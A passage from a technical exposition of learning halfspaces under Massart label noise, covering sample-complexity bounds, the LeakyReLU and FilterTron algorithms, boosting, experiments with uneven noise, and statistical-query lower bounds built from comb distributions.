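Label error also doesn't reliably rank the other rules by target error. The feature from the example above, used as a hypothesis, has a target error of only 5 percent, but its label error is 0.5155, worse than random guessing. The opposite rule is wrong on 95 percent of inputs but has a lower label error, 0.4845. A student that compared only these two rules by label error would choose the one that is almost always wrong. Under Massart noise, only the target is guaranteed to have the lowest label error, so to guarantee a target error of ε the student needs a rule whose label error is within 2γε of OPT.

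### How many labels are enough

Massart and Nédélec bound the expected excess label error of the rule that disagrees with the fewest of n labels. If the target belongs to a class of VC dimension d and 2γ is larger than √(d/n), the excess is at most a constant times

d/(2γn) × (1 + log(4γ²n/d)).

For a smaller edge, the bound is a constant times √(d/n), the same as when the noise is unrestricted. No algorithm, however much computing time it has, can guarantee an excess error below the smaller of d/(2γn) and √(d/n), up to a constant.

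To turn this into a bound on target error, the student must aim for an excess label error of 2γε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of labels is then

n ≈ d/(4γ²ε).

The same number is necessary in the worst case. Massart and Nédélec construct hard cases in which the flip probability is exactly η wherever the candidate targets differ, so the excess label error equals 2γ times the target error.

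For a class of VC dimension 100, such as halfspaces in 99 dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the formula gives 100/(4 × 0.0001 × 0.1), or 2.5 million labels. If every label were correct, about d/ε = 1,000 would be enough. Hanneke and colleagues note that this clean-label rate is achievable without a logarithmic factor, though not always by a proper learner. A student whose supervisor is right 51 percent of the time on every input therefore needs about 2,500 times as many labels as one with a perfect supervisor.

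To see where the 2.5 million comes from, suppose that the class can label 100 inputs in every possible combination, and that each input turns up with probability 0.001. A student that guesses all of these labels is wrong on about half of them, which adds about 0.05 to its target error. With correct labels, the student would need to see each input only once, but if the supervisor is right 51 percent of the time, it needs on the order of 1/(2γ)² = 2,500 labels of the same input to tell which answer the supervisor gives more often. The correct answer should then appear about 1,275 times and the wrong one about 1,225 times, and this lead of 50 is about as large as the typical random variation. Since each input turns up once in a thousand examples, the student needs about 2.5 million examples.

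This also explains why the sample size grows as 1/ε rather than as 1/ε², the rate in Angluin and Laird's bound. Only the examples on which a rule and the target differ affect the student's comparison of the two. If the rule's target error is small, the target fits the labels only slightly better on average, but the comparison also has less random variation that could hide the difference.

Whether the logarithmic factor is needed depends on the class. Massart and Nédélec show that it is unnecessary if the class consists of all labellings of a fixed set of d inputs. For halfspaces in two or more dimensions, it is unavoidable for every algorithm, apart from a possible factor of 1 − h that they could not remove. In the example, 1 − h is 0.98, so it makes almost no difference. With a natural logarithm and the constants still left out, the full bound gives about 12 million instead of 2.5 million.

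These bounds depend on the noise at each input, not only on the average. Massart and Nédélec compare their bound with an earlier one by Devroye and Lugosi, which is about √(OPT × d/n). If every label is wrong with probability 1/4, then 10,000 labels and d = 100 give an excess error of about 0.05 by the earlier bound and 0.02 by the newer one, again without constants and logarithms. The ratio between the two grows with more data, because the newer bound shrinks as 1/n and the earlier one as 1/√n.

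### Different versions of the bound

Later papers quote the sample size in different forms, partly because they use ε for different errors. Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, attribute to Massart and Nédélec a bound of

d log(1/ε) / ((1 − 2η)² ε)

labels for a label error of OPT + ε. The original has only the first power of 1 − 2η for label error. The second power is correct if ε is the target error. Nasser and Tiegel state their version for noise bounds that stay a fixed distance below 1/2, where the extra factor is only a constant. That many labels are also enough for a smaller edge, but then the formula greatly overstates how many the student needs.

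*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* gives a simpler number of labels for the same label error, d/ε², which holds for any noise bound, including 1/2. As Nasser and Tiegel point out, a learner needs that many labels only if 1 − 2η is at most about √(d/n).

In the example above, a target error of 0.1 requires an excess label error of 0.002. The three formulas then give very different answers.

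| Source | Labels for excess label error ε, without logarithms | At d = 100, γ = 0.01, ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Massart and Nédélec | d/((1 − 2η)ε) | 2.5 million |
| *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* | d/ε² | 25 million |
| Nasser and Tiegel | d/((1 − 2η)²ε) | 125 million |

All three numbers are sufficient up to constants and logarithmic factors, but only the first is close to necessary when the supervisor's edge is this small.

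### Enough labels, but no fast way to use them

Massart and Nédélec's bound assumes that the student can find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The student can't check every halfspace here, because halfspaces in 99 dimensions can split 2.5 million points in more than 10^470 ways.

No efficient algorithm is likely to work for arbitrary labels. Papers cited in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* prove that, under adversarial label noise, finding a halfspace that does even slightly better than guessing is NP-hard. Diochnos adds that finding a good halfspace is NP-hard even if the rule behind the labels is a simple AND.

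These results rule out the obvious way of turning the sample bound into a fast algorithm, unless the student can exploit the special form of the noise. They don't prove that learning under Massart noise is hard, because the labels in the hard cases need not be ones that a Massart supervisor could plausibly produce. A student might also find the target without minimising disagreements, as happens for ANDs under random classification noise.

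Sloan asked in 1988 whether any fast algorithm could learn ORs of yes-or-no variables, a very simple kind of halfspace, under this noise. In 1997, Edith Cohen asked the same about halfspaces in general, and Avrim Blum highlighted the problem in a 2003 tutorial. Until 2019, no known fast algorithm could reach even 49 percent label error on halfspaces when the supervisor was wrong at most 1 percent of the time on each input.

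## Fast algorithms that reach the noise bound

*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos, 2019) gives a polynomial-time learner for halfspaces that does much better than this. Its label error is at most η + ε for every marginal distribution and every noise bound η below 1/2. With 1 percent noise, the label error is about 1 percent. The guarantee depends on η, not on the average error OPT, and how much the learner learns about the target depends on the gap between η and OPT.

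### The LeakyReLU loss

The two labels are +1 and −1, and the halfspaces considered here have hyperplanes that pass through the origin. This loses no generality, because a threshold can be expressed as the weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1. Such a halfspace has a weight vector w and labels the input x with the sign of w·x. If w has length 1, then |w·x| is the distance from x to the hyperplane, which serves as a measure of confidence in the predicted label.

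Minimising the number of disagreements with the labels is infeasible, so the algorithm minimises a convex substitute, which gradient methods can do quickly. For a parameter λ between 0 and 1/2, the LeakyReLU loss of w on one example is

- (1 − λ)|w·x| if w disagrees with the supervisor's label, and
- −λ|w·x| if w agrees with it.

Let err(x) be the probability that w disagrees with the supervisor's label at x. The expected loss at x is then

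err(x) × (1 − λ)|w·x| − (1 − err(x)) × λ|w·x| = (err(x) − λ)|w·x|.

The loss is therefore negative at inputs where the label error is below λ and positive where it is above λ. The target has weight vector w\*, and its err(x) is the flip probability η(x), so its expected loss at x is (η(x) − λ)|w\*·x|. If λ is at least η, this is never positive, whatever flip probabilities the adversary chose. If the inputs have length at most 1 and a margin ρ, the target's average loss is at most −ρ(λ − OPT). The rest of the analysis does not use the Massart condition.

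Under random classification noise with λ = η, an input contributes zero to this loss if w labels it correctly and (1 − 2η)|w·x| if not, so minimising the loss over nonzero w gives a rule that makes no mistakes. Under Massart noise, another vector can have a lower loss than the target, because the factor |w·x| lets a few inputs far from the hyperplane outweigh many inputs near it.

For example, suppose that 40 percent of inputs are at (1, 0) and 60 percent at (−0.1, 0.1), and that all are truly positive and always labeled correctly. Massart noise allows this under any noise bound. A weight vector proportional to (1, 11) labels both points correctly, and its boundary is about 0.09 from each. With λ = 0.49, its average loss is about −0.044. The vector of length 1 with the lowest loss is roughly (0.98, 0.18). Its average loss is −0.168, but it labels the second point negative, so it is wrong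 on 60 percent of the inputs even though every label in the data is correct.

Changing the loss function does not solve the problem. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos consider every loss that is a decreasing convex function of y(w·x), where y is the label. For each one, they construct a two-dimensional distribution with margin ρ on which the minimiser has a label error of at least min(η/(8ρ), 1/2). At η = 0.49, the minimiser can do no better than guessing even at a margin as large as 0.12.

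### Setting aside the confident inputs

The bad vector in the example classifies the first point correctly and with more confidence, since that point is 0.98 from its hyperplane and the second is only 0.08 away. More generally, if w has negative average loss, there is some distance T such that its label error is below λ on the inputs at least T from its hyperplane.

To see why, pick T at random between 0 and 1. An input x is at least T from the hyperplane with probability |w·x|. Averaging over T therefore gives

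average over T of E[(err(x) − λ) × 1{|w·x| ≥ T}] = E[(err(x) − λ)|w·x|],

and the right-hand side is the average loss of w, which is negative. An average can only be negative if at least one of the values is negative, so there is a T for which err(x) is below λ on average over the inputs beyond T. A more careful version of the argument shows that this region is not too small. If the average loss is −ℓ, some T gives a region with probability at least ℓ/(2λ) and label error at most λ − ℓ/2.

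The algorithm uses this fact repeatedly:

1. It sets λ = η + ε and runs stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts w a little after each random example, until the loss is close to its minimum.
2. It uses fresh examples to find the distance T beyond which w has the lowest label error, considering only distances that capture at least a fraction ρε of the inputs.
3. It fixes the labels that w gives to the inputs beyond T and sets those inputs aside.
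4. It repeats these steps on the remaining inputs, and stops when they make up less than a fraction ε of the total.

The remaining inputs still satisfy the noise bound and the margin condition, so the target still has negative loss on them and the next round can succeed too. The rounds produce a decision list of weight vectors, each paired with a distance. To label a fresh input, the student finds the first vector in the list whose boundary is at least the paired distance from the input, and uses that vector's label. The label error is at most about η + ε on the inputs that each vector labels, so the same bound holds for the whole list.

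In the example, the first round sets aside the point (1, 0). In the second round, only (−0.1, 0.1) is left, and the algorithm finds a vector that points towards it. This second vector would label (1, 0) negative, but the list never uses it for that point, so the two vectors together label every point correctly.

With a margin, the algorithm needs about 1/(ρε) rounds and 1/(ρ³ε⁵) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Without a margin, it requires the coordinates to be integers with at most b bits. In each round, it discards outliers (inputs that lie unusually far out in some direction) and rescales the rest so that they spread out in every direction. No hyperplane can then be very close to all of them, which can replace the margin in the analysis. This version needs on the order of d³b³/ε⁵ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

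The student doesn't need to know η exactly. It can run the algorithm with a range of values of λ, limiting the number of rounds, and keep the hypothesis with the lowest label error on fresh examples.

If OPT is below η, the label error can fall slightly below η, but the proven gain is tiny, about 0.00014 for a margin of 0.1, a noise bound of 0.49 and an OPT of 0.01. Replacing LeakyReLU with another convex loss would not help much either. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos show that, when the margin is small, no method that minimises a convex loss and keeps the confident inputs can guarantee a label error below about η/4 on those inputs.

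### Learning a single halfspace

A decision list of many halfspaces is harder to interpret than one halfspace. *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proper learner, meaning one that outputs a single halfspace, with label error η + ε. The learner relies on the target having negative loss on the original distribution and on every reweighting of the inputs. If it finds a reweighting on which its current halfspace has zero or positive loss, the target does better there, and the gradient of the loss gives a direction in which to move the halfspace.

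Searching over all reweightings is infeasible, so Chen and colleagues' algorithm, FilterTron, searches only over slabs. A slab consists of the inputs within some distance r of the current hyperplane, where the halfspace's predictions are least confident. Chen and colleagues prove that if the current label error is at least λ + 2ε, then some slab containing at least a fraction 2ε of the inputs has nonnegative loss. The algorithm finds the slab with the highest loss and takes a gradient step on that slab's loss.

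Each step makes at least about ρε/8 of progress towards the target. Both weight vectors have length at most 1, which limits the number of such steps, so the algorithm must find a halfspace with label error η + ε within 145/(ρ²ε²) steps. For ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 145 million steps. In the two-point example, the slab with the highest loss around the bad vector contains only (−0.1, 0.1), so the step adds a multiple of that point to w and tilts the hyperplane in the right direction.

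This is consistent with the result that minimising a convex loss fails, because that result assumes a fixed loss, while FilterTron chooses a new slab, and so a new loss, for each halfspace it tries.

Chen and colleagues also reduce the number of examples to about d/(ρ²ε³) by replacing gradient steps with a cutting-plane method, which repeatedly rules out part of the space of possible weight vectors. In their version for inputs without a margin, the number of examples also grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε⁵. In the worst case, every learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε² examples, even with unlimited computing time.

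The same method can turn any accurate classifier into a halfspace with nearly the same label error. Suppose the learner can query this classifier, called the teacher, on any input. If the teacher has a lower label error than the learner's halfspace, the learner finds inputs on which the two disagree. Exactly one of them matches the training label on each such input, so the halfspace's label error there must be above 1/2. This exceeds any possible noise bound, so FilterTron can improve the halfspace by training on those inputs. It continues until the halfspace's label error is within ε of the teacher's. At η = 0.49, a teacher with a label error of 1 percent lets the learner find a halfspace with a label error of about 1 percent, whereas the guarantee without a teacher is only 49 percent.

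### Noise as a change of distribution

Some classes allow a better guarantee than η + ε. In 2009, Valiant modeled evolution as a form of learning, in which random mutations change a rule and selection keeps the better variants. A class of rules is evolvable if this process can reach any rule in the class efficiently. Feldman showed that the evolvable classes are exactly those learnable from correlations alone, meaning approximate averages of the label times a function of the input.

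Chen and colleagues noticed that Massart noise affects correlations in a simple way. For any function G of the input,

E[y × G(x)] = E[(1 − 2η(x)) × f(x) × G(x)].

Noise at x therefore has the same effect as correct labels on an input that appears less often. An input with flip probability 0.49 has 0.02 times the weight of one whose label is always correct. An algorithm that uses only correlations can't distinguish noisy labels from correct labels on a different marginal distribution, except that the noise multiplies every correlation by 1 − 2 × OPT. The student doesn't know this factor, but it can try a grid of values and keep the hypothesis with the lowest label error.

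If the algorithm works for every marginal distribution, it also works for the reweighted one. By the excess-error identity, target error of ε on the reweighted distribution means excess label error of at most ε on the original one. Any class that is evolvable for all distributions is therefore learnable under Massart noise with label error close to OPT.

Halfspaces are not one of these classes. Feldman had already proved that no fast algorithm using only correlations can learn even ANDs of yes-or-no variables under every distribution. Chen and colleagues combined this result with the connection in the other direction to give the first evidence that reaching OPT + ε is hard for halfspaces.

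### Experiments with uneven noise

Chen and colleagues compared FilterTron with logistic regression, gradient descent on the LeakyReLU loss, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Every method except the random forest outputs a single halfspace.

Their synthetic inputs have two coordinates. Half come from a round Gaussian, and half from one that is stretched along the first coordinate (variance 8) and nearly flat along the second (variance 0.024). The correct label is the sign of the first coordinate. The adversary flips labels, with probability η, only when the second coordinate is above 0.3. About 20 percent of inputs meet this condition, so even at η = 0.45 about 91 percent of the labels are correct. For each η from 0.05 to 0.45, in steps of 0.05, they ran the experiment 50 times with 1,000 training examples and 250 test examples, both with noisy labels.

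When every label had the same chance of being wrong, the other methods performed about as well as FilterTron, particularly at high noise rates. Under the Massart adversary, logistic regression and LeakyReLU gradient descent did much worse, although this adversary flips fewer labels. Its uneven noise creates a false correlation between the second coordinate and the label, which pulls the hyperplanes of both methods in the wrong direction. The random forest did well in both cases.

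A second experiment used the UCI Adult dataset, which has demographic information on 48,842 people, 23.9 percent of whom earn more than $50,000 a year. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than that amount. The adversary chose one of three groups (African Americans, women or immigrants), left its labels alone, and flipped everyone else's with probability η, for values of η up to 0.4.

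African Americans make up 9.6 percent of the dataset, and about one in eight of them has a high income, compared with about 25 percent of everyone else. Because most people in the data have low incomes, flipping labels outside the group creates more high-income labels than it removes. At η = 0.4, about 45 percent of people outside the group have a high-income label. A method that fits the labels well overall can then learn to treat being African American as a sign of low income.

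All four methods had very similar overall accuracy. FilterTron identified noticeably more of the high-income people in the chosen group than logistic regression or LeakyReLU gradient descent, and about as many as the random forest. Chen and colleagues then hid the relevant demographic fields from the learners. Logistic regression still missed many more high-income African Americans as η rose, but LeakyReLU gradient descent now missed the fewest at high noise rates, though its overall accuracy was slightly lower.

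These results show that uneven noise can harm standard methods in ways that don't show up in overall accuracy. They are weaker evidence for FilterTron, since the random forest did about as well without a comparable guarantee. FilterTron's guarantee doesn't explain its success either, because at η = 0.45 in the synthetic experiment it only bounds the label error at about 45 percent, while the target's label error is about 9 percent.

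### What the guarantee is worth at η = 0.49

The gap between η and OPT matters most when the noise bound is close to 1/2. Suppose first that every label is wrong with probability 0.49. Then η and OPT are both 0.49, so a label error of η + ε is within ε of the best possible. The excess label error is 0.02 times the target error, so the target error is at most 50ε. The student can recover the target with 99 percent accuracy by setting ε = 0.0002.

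Now suppose the flip probability is 0.49 on only 2 percent of inputs and zero on the rest. The supervisor is right 99 percent of the time, and OPT is 0.0098. With the same ε, the guarantee still allows a label error of 0.4902. A hypothesis could reach that error by being wrong on all of the noisy inputs, which adds only 0.0004 to its label error, and on clean inputs that make up 48 percent of the total. It would then be wrong on half of all inputs, about fifty times as often as the supervisor.

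The guarantee can be even weaker. In the earlier example, where a feature matches the target 95 percent of the time, the opposite rule had a label error of 0.4845, which is below η, even though it was wrong on 95 percent of inputs.

| Where the flip probability is 0.49 (zero elsewhere) | Supervisor's accuracy | Label error guaranteed | Target error this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 51% | 0.4902 | 1% |
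| 95% of inputs | 53% | 0.4902 | 96% |
| 2% of inputs | 99% | 0.4902 | 50% |

These are the worst hypotheses that satisfy the guarantee, and the algorithm may do better on particular data. But the student can't easily tell which case it is in, because it can measure its label error on fresh examples but not OPT. A measured label error of 0.49 could come from a nearly perfect hypothesis, as in the first row, or from a useless one, as in the last.

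The guarantee is much more informative when the noise bound η is small. Wherever a hypothesis is wrong about the target, it disagrees with the supervisor's label with probability at least 1 − η, so a label error of η + ε means a target error of at most (η + ε)/(1 − η). Ignoring ε, this bound is about 1 percent at η = 0.01 and 96 percent at η = 0.49.

Even in the favourable case, the bounds call for a very large number of examples. For d = 100, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0002, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is about 3 × 10²¹ examples for the 2019 algorithm and about 10¹⁵ for the cutting-plane version by Chen and colleagues. A student with unlimited computing time needs about 25 million. Both algorithms run in polynomial time, but their bounds are far too large to be practical for a supervisor this weak.

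### Boosting weak learners

Boosting combines many inaccurate hypotheses into an accurate one. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) examines how accurate boosting can be under Massart noise, including whether it can bring the error below η. The result applies to any class of rules that has a weak learner, not only to halfspaces.

A weak learner is an algorithm that does slightly better than guessing on every distribution. Here, a weak learner with parameters α and τ must output, with probability at least 2/3, a hypothesis with label error at most 1/2 − τ, for any marginal distribution, any target in the class and any Massart noise with a bound below 1/2 − α. The parameter τ is called the advantage. A booster runs the weak learner many times. Before each run, it changes the distribution by randomly discarding some examples, usually those that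 the earlier hypotheses already label correctly, so that the weak learner has to find something new about the target.

Discarding examples can make the noise worse. Suppose that an input's label is wrong 30 percent of the time and that the earlier hypotheses all label this input correctly. If the booster keeps only a third of the examples that agree with those hypotheses and all of the examples that disagree, the correct label has relative weight 0.7/3 ≈ 0.23 and the wrong one has weight 0.3, so about 56 percent of the remaining labels for this input are wrong. This is no longer Massart noise, so the weak learner's guarantee does not apply.

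To prevent this, the booster scores each input by adding up the votes of the earlier hypotheses. Once the score is far enough from zero, the booster withholds that input from the weak learner, whichever label it has. It then checks its label error on the withheld inputs. If this error is above η + ε, the scores were too far from zero, so the booster moves them back towards zero and returns those inputs to the weak learner's data. It stops when the inputs it hasn't withheld carry very little weight.

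The booster calls the weak learner on the order of log²(1/η)/τ² times and reaches a label error of η + ε, for any ε ≥ 8ηα/(1 − 2α). Diakonikolas and colleagues use it to give the first efficient Massart learner for unions of high-dimensional rectangles, which runs in time polynomial in the dimension for any fixed number of rectangles. They also note that the 2019 algorithm for halfspaces can be seen as a special kind of boosting, which explains why neither method guarantees an error below η.

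They prove that no efficient black-box booster can do much better if one-way functions exist. A black-box booster can choose the weak learner's data and use its hypotheses, but cannot inspect how it works. The proof uses a target that looks random to any efficient algorithm and is positive on slightly more than a fraction η of inputs. The labels of a tiny share of the negative inputs are wrong with probability η, and all other labels are correct.

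Suppose η = 0.4 and α = 0.01. In the construction, 40.08 percent of inputs are positive, and the weak learner predicts "negative" for nearly everything. Without reweighting, this prediction is right about 60 percent of the time, so the weak learner satisfies its guarantee without giving the booster any useful information. The booster can lower that accuracy to about 50 percent by discarding negative examples until both labels are about equally common. But this also discards correct labels for the noisy inputs, which raises their flip probability from 0.4 to about 0.499. That exceeds the limit of 1/2 − α = 0.49, so the weak learner is no longer guaranteed to do better than guessing.

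The booster can't remove the noisy inputs either, because inputs almost never repeat and nothing distinguishes a negative input with a wrong label from a truly positive one. The booster is left with a label error of about 40 percent, although fewer than one label in 250,000 is wrong. The lower bound applies only to boosters that treat the weak learner as a black box, so an algorithm that uses the structure of a particular class could still do better.

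### Weak learners and weak supervisors

Boosting can overcome the weakness of a weak learner but not that of a weak supervisor, even if both are right 51 percent of the time. If there is no noise and three hypotheses are each wrong on a different third of the inputs, their majority vote is right everywhere. The booster can encourage hypotheses to err on different inputs by giving more weight to those the first hypothesis got wrong, because the weak learner must then do better than guessing on data in which those inputs are common.

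A supervisor doesn't have to meet this requirement. Its flip probability at each input stays the same however the student reweights the data. If its labels for some inputs are wrong 49 percent of the time, they will still be wrong that often when the student sees more of those inputs. A majority vote over about 2,500 labels of the same input still helps, but only for inputs that recur. The vote works because the supervisor is right more often than wrong on that input, and it doesn't force the supervisor to correct its mistakes.

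A Massart booster has to deal with both kinds of weakness, because the weak learner trains on the supervisor's labels. More rounds can make up for a small advantage τ, but they can't guarantee a label error below η. If η = 0.01 and α is small, the booster can turn hypotheses with a label error of 49 percent into one with a label error close to 1 percent. If η = 0.49, the guaranteed improvement over guessing is at most one percentage point. Even this requires α to be below about 0.0025, so the weak learner must already work when up to 49.75 percent of labels are wrong. Its advantage τ can't exceed α, because under uniform noise at a rate just below 1/2 − α, even the target has nearly that label error. Ignoring constants, the booster would then need about 80,000 calls to the weak learner to gain less than one percentage point.

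## Why fast algorithms appear unable to beat the noise bound

The 2019 algorithm, FilterTron and boosting all guarantee a label error of about η, but no lower, even when OPT is close to zero. Lower bounds published since 2020 suggest that no fast algorithm can do better. The sharpest apply to statistical query algorithms, a family that includes nearly every known method for learning from noisy labels. A less precise bound covers every polynomial-time algorithm but depends on a cryptographic assumption.

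### Algorithms that see only averages

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm learns only from approximate averages. In each query, it chooses a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. It receives a number within τ of the average of q over the data distribution. For example, q could be 1 if the label matches the sign of the input's third coordinate and 0 otherwise. The algorithm must succeed for any answers within the tolerance.

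A learner with real examples can answer a query to within tolerance τ by averaging q over about 1/τ² of them, so a tolerance of 0.001 requires about a million examples. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm is efficient if both the number of queries and 1/τ are polynomial in the dimension.

Gradient descent fits this model because the gradient of an average loss is itself an average. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* also lists spectral and moment-based methods, and local search such as expectation maximisation. According to Chen and colleagues, every algorithm for Massart noise known in 2020 fits too.

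The main exception is Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, which easily learns parity rules from correct labels. No efficient SQ algorithm can do this. SQ algorithms query only averages over the data, and any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all bit strings, so a query that reveals something about one rule gives almost no information about the others.

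SQ algorithms receive so little information that we can prove limits on them without relying on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. However, an algorithm outside the model might still succeed, as the parity example shows.

### The first lower bound

Chen and colleagues gave the first SQ lower bound for Massart halfspaces. Their targets are ANDs of k out of n uniformly random bits. With correct labels, each of the k relevant bits would be slightly correlated with the label, and a learner could find them one at a time. The adversary chooses flip probabilities that cancel these correlations, as well as the correlation between the label and the parity of any group of up to k/3 bits. A query is then informative only if it singles out more than k/3 of the relevant bits at once, and there are too many such groups to try.

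An SQ algorithm needs at least (n/8k)^(k/9) queries, or a tolerance finer than the inverse of that number, to get within 2^(−k)/12 of OPT. If k grows slowly with n, this number of queries grows faster than any polynomial in n.

However, the theorem leaves a lot of room for fast algorithms. An AND of k bits is true on only a fraction 2^(−k) of the inputs, so a student that always answers "no" is already within 2^(−k) of OPT. The noise bound in the construction is also tiny, at 2^(−ck) for some constant c between 0 and 1, and OPT is about half of it. An algorithm with a label error of twice OPT would not contradict the theorem. (*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* describes the result as applying when OPT is close to 1/2, which does not match the theorem as Chen and colleagues state it.)

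### A comb in a hidden direction

Nasser and Tiegel closed the gap between the SQ lower bounds and the known algorithms in 2022, building on the construction in *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness*. Their hard instance is a data distribution in which a fraction 1 − η of the labels are positive. The rule "always positive" therefore has label error η, and no efficient SQ algorithm can find a better rule.

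The inputs at first have m dimensions. Only their position along one direction v, which the learner doesn't know, is related to the label. This position, z = v·x, follows a distribution A when the label is positive and a distribution B when it is negative. In every direction perpendicular to v, the inputs follow a standard Gaussian whatever their label.

Distribution A looks like a comb. It keeps the density of a standard Gaussian only on narrow intervals, or teeth, centred on the multiples of some spacing s. Each tooth extends a distance t < s/8 to either side of its centre. Multiplying the density on the teeth by s/(2t) brings the total probability back to almost exactly 1.

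Distribution B is the same comb as A, except that the 2K + 1 teeth nearest zero are shifted sideways by 4t into A's gaps. The other teeth are unchanged, so A and B are identical in the tails.

The target is negative on the teeth that moved and positive everywhere else. This gives three kinds of input.

| Position along v | Labels that occur | Target | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, on a tooth of A | Positive only | Positive | 0 |
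| Centre, on a shifted tooth of B | Negative only | Negative | 0 |
| Tails, on any tooth | Positive with probability 1 − η, negative with probability η | Positive | η |

The labels therefore have Massart noise with bound η, and every flip probability is either 0 or η. OPT is η times the share of inputs in the tails, which can be very small. If the tails begin 2.58 standard deviations from the centre, they contain about 1 percent of the inputs. (The proof puts them further out than it needs to, at 4√ln(1/ζ) standard deviations if OPT has to be below ζ. For ζ = 0.01, this is 8.6.)

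The only difficulty is finding v. A learner that knew v could project each input onto v, see which teeth have mostly negative labels, and reproduce the target.

### Turning the comb into a halfspace

The target above is a polynomial threshold rule, which labels an input by the sign of a polynomial. It is not a halfspace, because it switches between positive and negative many times along v. For a tooth that runs from a to b, the product (z − a)(z − b) is negative inside the tooth and positive outside it. Multiplying these products for all 2K + 1 shifted teeth gives a polynomial of degree 4K + 2 that is negative on exactly those teeth. Since z is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, the polynomial also has degree 4K + 2 in those coordinates.

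Any polynomial threshold rule becomes a halfspace if the student is given more coordinates. For example, the rule "positive if x₁² + x₂² is at least 4" separates the outside of a circle from the inside, which no line in the plane can do. Now replace each point (x₁, x₂) by the list of all its monomials up to degree 2:

(1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²).

In these six dimensions the rule is a halfspace, because it only compares the sum of the fourth and sixth coordinates with 4.

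Nasser and Tiegel apply the same map to the comb. There are (m + D choose D) monomials of degree at most D in m variables, and this number is the dimension d of the final halfspace problem. The original coordinates are themselves monomials, so a learner can convert between them and the full list of monomials. A hypothesis for either version of the problem is therefore equally good for the other.

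The map greatly increases the dimension. With m = 20 and five shifted teeth, the degree is 10 and d is about 30 million. Finding v takes an SQ algorithm time exponential in m. Because m is much smaller than d, this lower bound is only slightly more than polynomial in d, but it still rules out efficient SQ algorithms.

The proof has to go through polynomials. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* explains that the probability of landing on one side of a hyperplane is almost fixed once a few low moments match those of a Gaussian. If the positive and negative examples both had such moments, they would fall on the target hyperplane's positive side about equally often. Massart noise doesn't allow this, because positive labels have to be more common on the positive side. A high-degree polynomial can switch sign often enough to avoid the conflict.

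### Why averages miss the direction

The k-th moment of a distribution is the average of z^k. The comb's moments nearly equal a Gaussian's because sums over evenly spaced points approximate Gaussian integrals very accurately. When very narrow teeth are one standard deviation apart, the variance differs from that of a standard Gaussian by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Halving the spacing reduces the difference to about 10⁻³². B matches nearly as well if its teeth slide a very short distance.

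We can see how this hides v by comparing the hard instance with pure noise, in which the inputs are Gaussian in every direction and each label is positive with probability 1 − η regardless of the input. Under pure noise, no hypothesis has a label error below η. If an algorithm could find a hypothesis with label error clearly below η on the hard instance, it could tell the two cases apart by using one more query to estimate that error. So proving that no efficient SQ algorithm can tell them apart also proves that none can find such a hypothesis.

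Suppose first that the student asks about means, variances, correlations between coordinates, or correlations between any of these and the label. These queries are low-degree polynomials, so their averages depend on v only through the first few moments of A and B. Those moments match a Gaussian's to within the tolerance, so the answers are the same as for pure noise, whatever v is.

A more complicated query can detect the comb, but only if it is aimed in nearly the right direction. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness* makes this precise by comparing two hard instances with hidden directions v and v′. If A and B match the first k moments of a Gaussian to within ν, the correlation between the ways in which the two instances differ from pure noise is at most about

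|v·v′|^(k+1) × χ² + ν²,

where χ² measures how far the densities of A and B are from the Gaussian density. For directions with |v·v′| = 0.1 and k = 20, the first factor is 10⁻²¹. In m dimensions, there are exponentially many directions whose pairwise products all stay below a fixed constant, so the corresponding instances have almost nothing in common. A query that reacts to one of them hardly reacts to the rest.

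If the oracle answers every query as it would under pure noise, each answer rules out only the few directions that would have given a noticeably different value. The learner therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance fine enough to detect the tiny mismatch in the moments.

The teeth of B can slide only a tiny distance without disturbing the moments, so they have to be extremely narrow. But narrow teeth have a very high density, which makes χ² too large for the earlier theorem to apply. Nasser and Tiegel solved this by using only directions that are closer to perpendicular. This makes |v·v′|^(k+1) small enough to compensate, but m is then somewhat larger.

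Noise on a small share of inputs can hide a pattern in all the others, as the target's polynomial p shows. Nearly all negative examples lie on the shifted teeth, where p is negative. Yet because the moments match, the average of p over the negative examples must be almost the same as over the positive ones, and can even be positive. The few negative examples in the tails make up the difference, since a polynomial of high degree takes enormous values there. For example, z¹⁰ grows by a factor of about a million between one and four standard deviations. These rare mislabelled inputs therefore cancel the evidence from the correctly labelled ones in every low-degree average.

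### The bound and what it means for a weak supervisor

Nasser and Tiegel prove that, for any η above 0 and up to 1/2, no efficient SQ algorithm can learn halfspaces in d dimensions with a label error more than negligibly below η, where "negligibly" means by an amount that shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. This holds even for improper learners, and even if OPT is as small as 2^(−(log d)^a), for any constant a below 1, and every flip probability is 0 or η. Since the known algorithms reach η + ε and fit the SQ model, the bound is tight for SQ algorithms.

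For example, suppose that 1 percent of inputs have a flip probability of 0.49 and all other labels are correct. OPT is 0.0049, so the supervisor is right about 99.5 percent of the time. An efficient SQ student still cannot guarantee a label error below 0.49. The excess label error is then at least

0.49 − 0.0049 = 0.4851,

and the target error can never be smaller than the excess label error. The student is therefore wrong about the target on at least 48.5 percent of inputs, roughly a hundred times as often as its supervisor.

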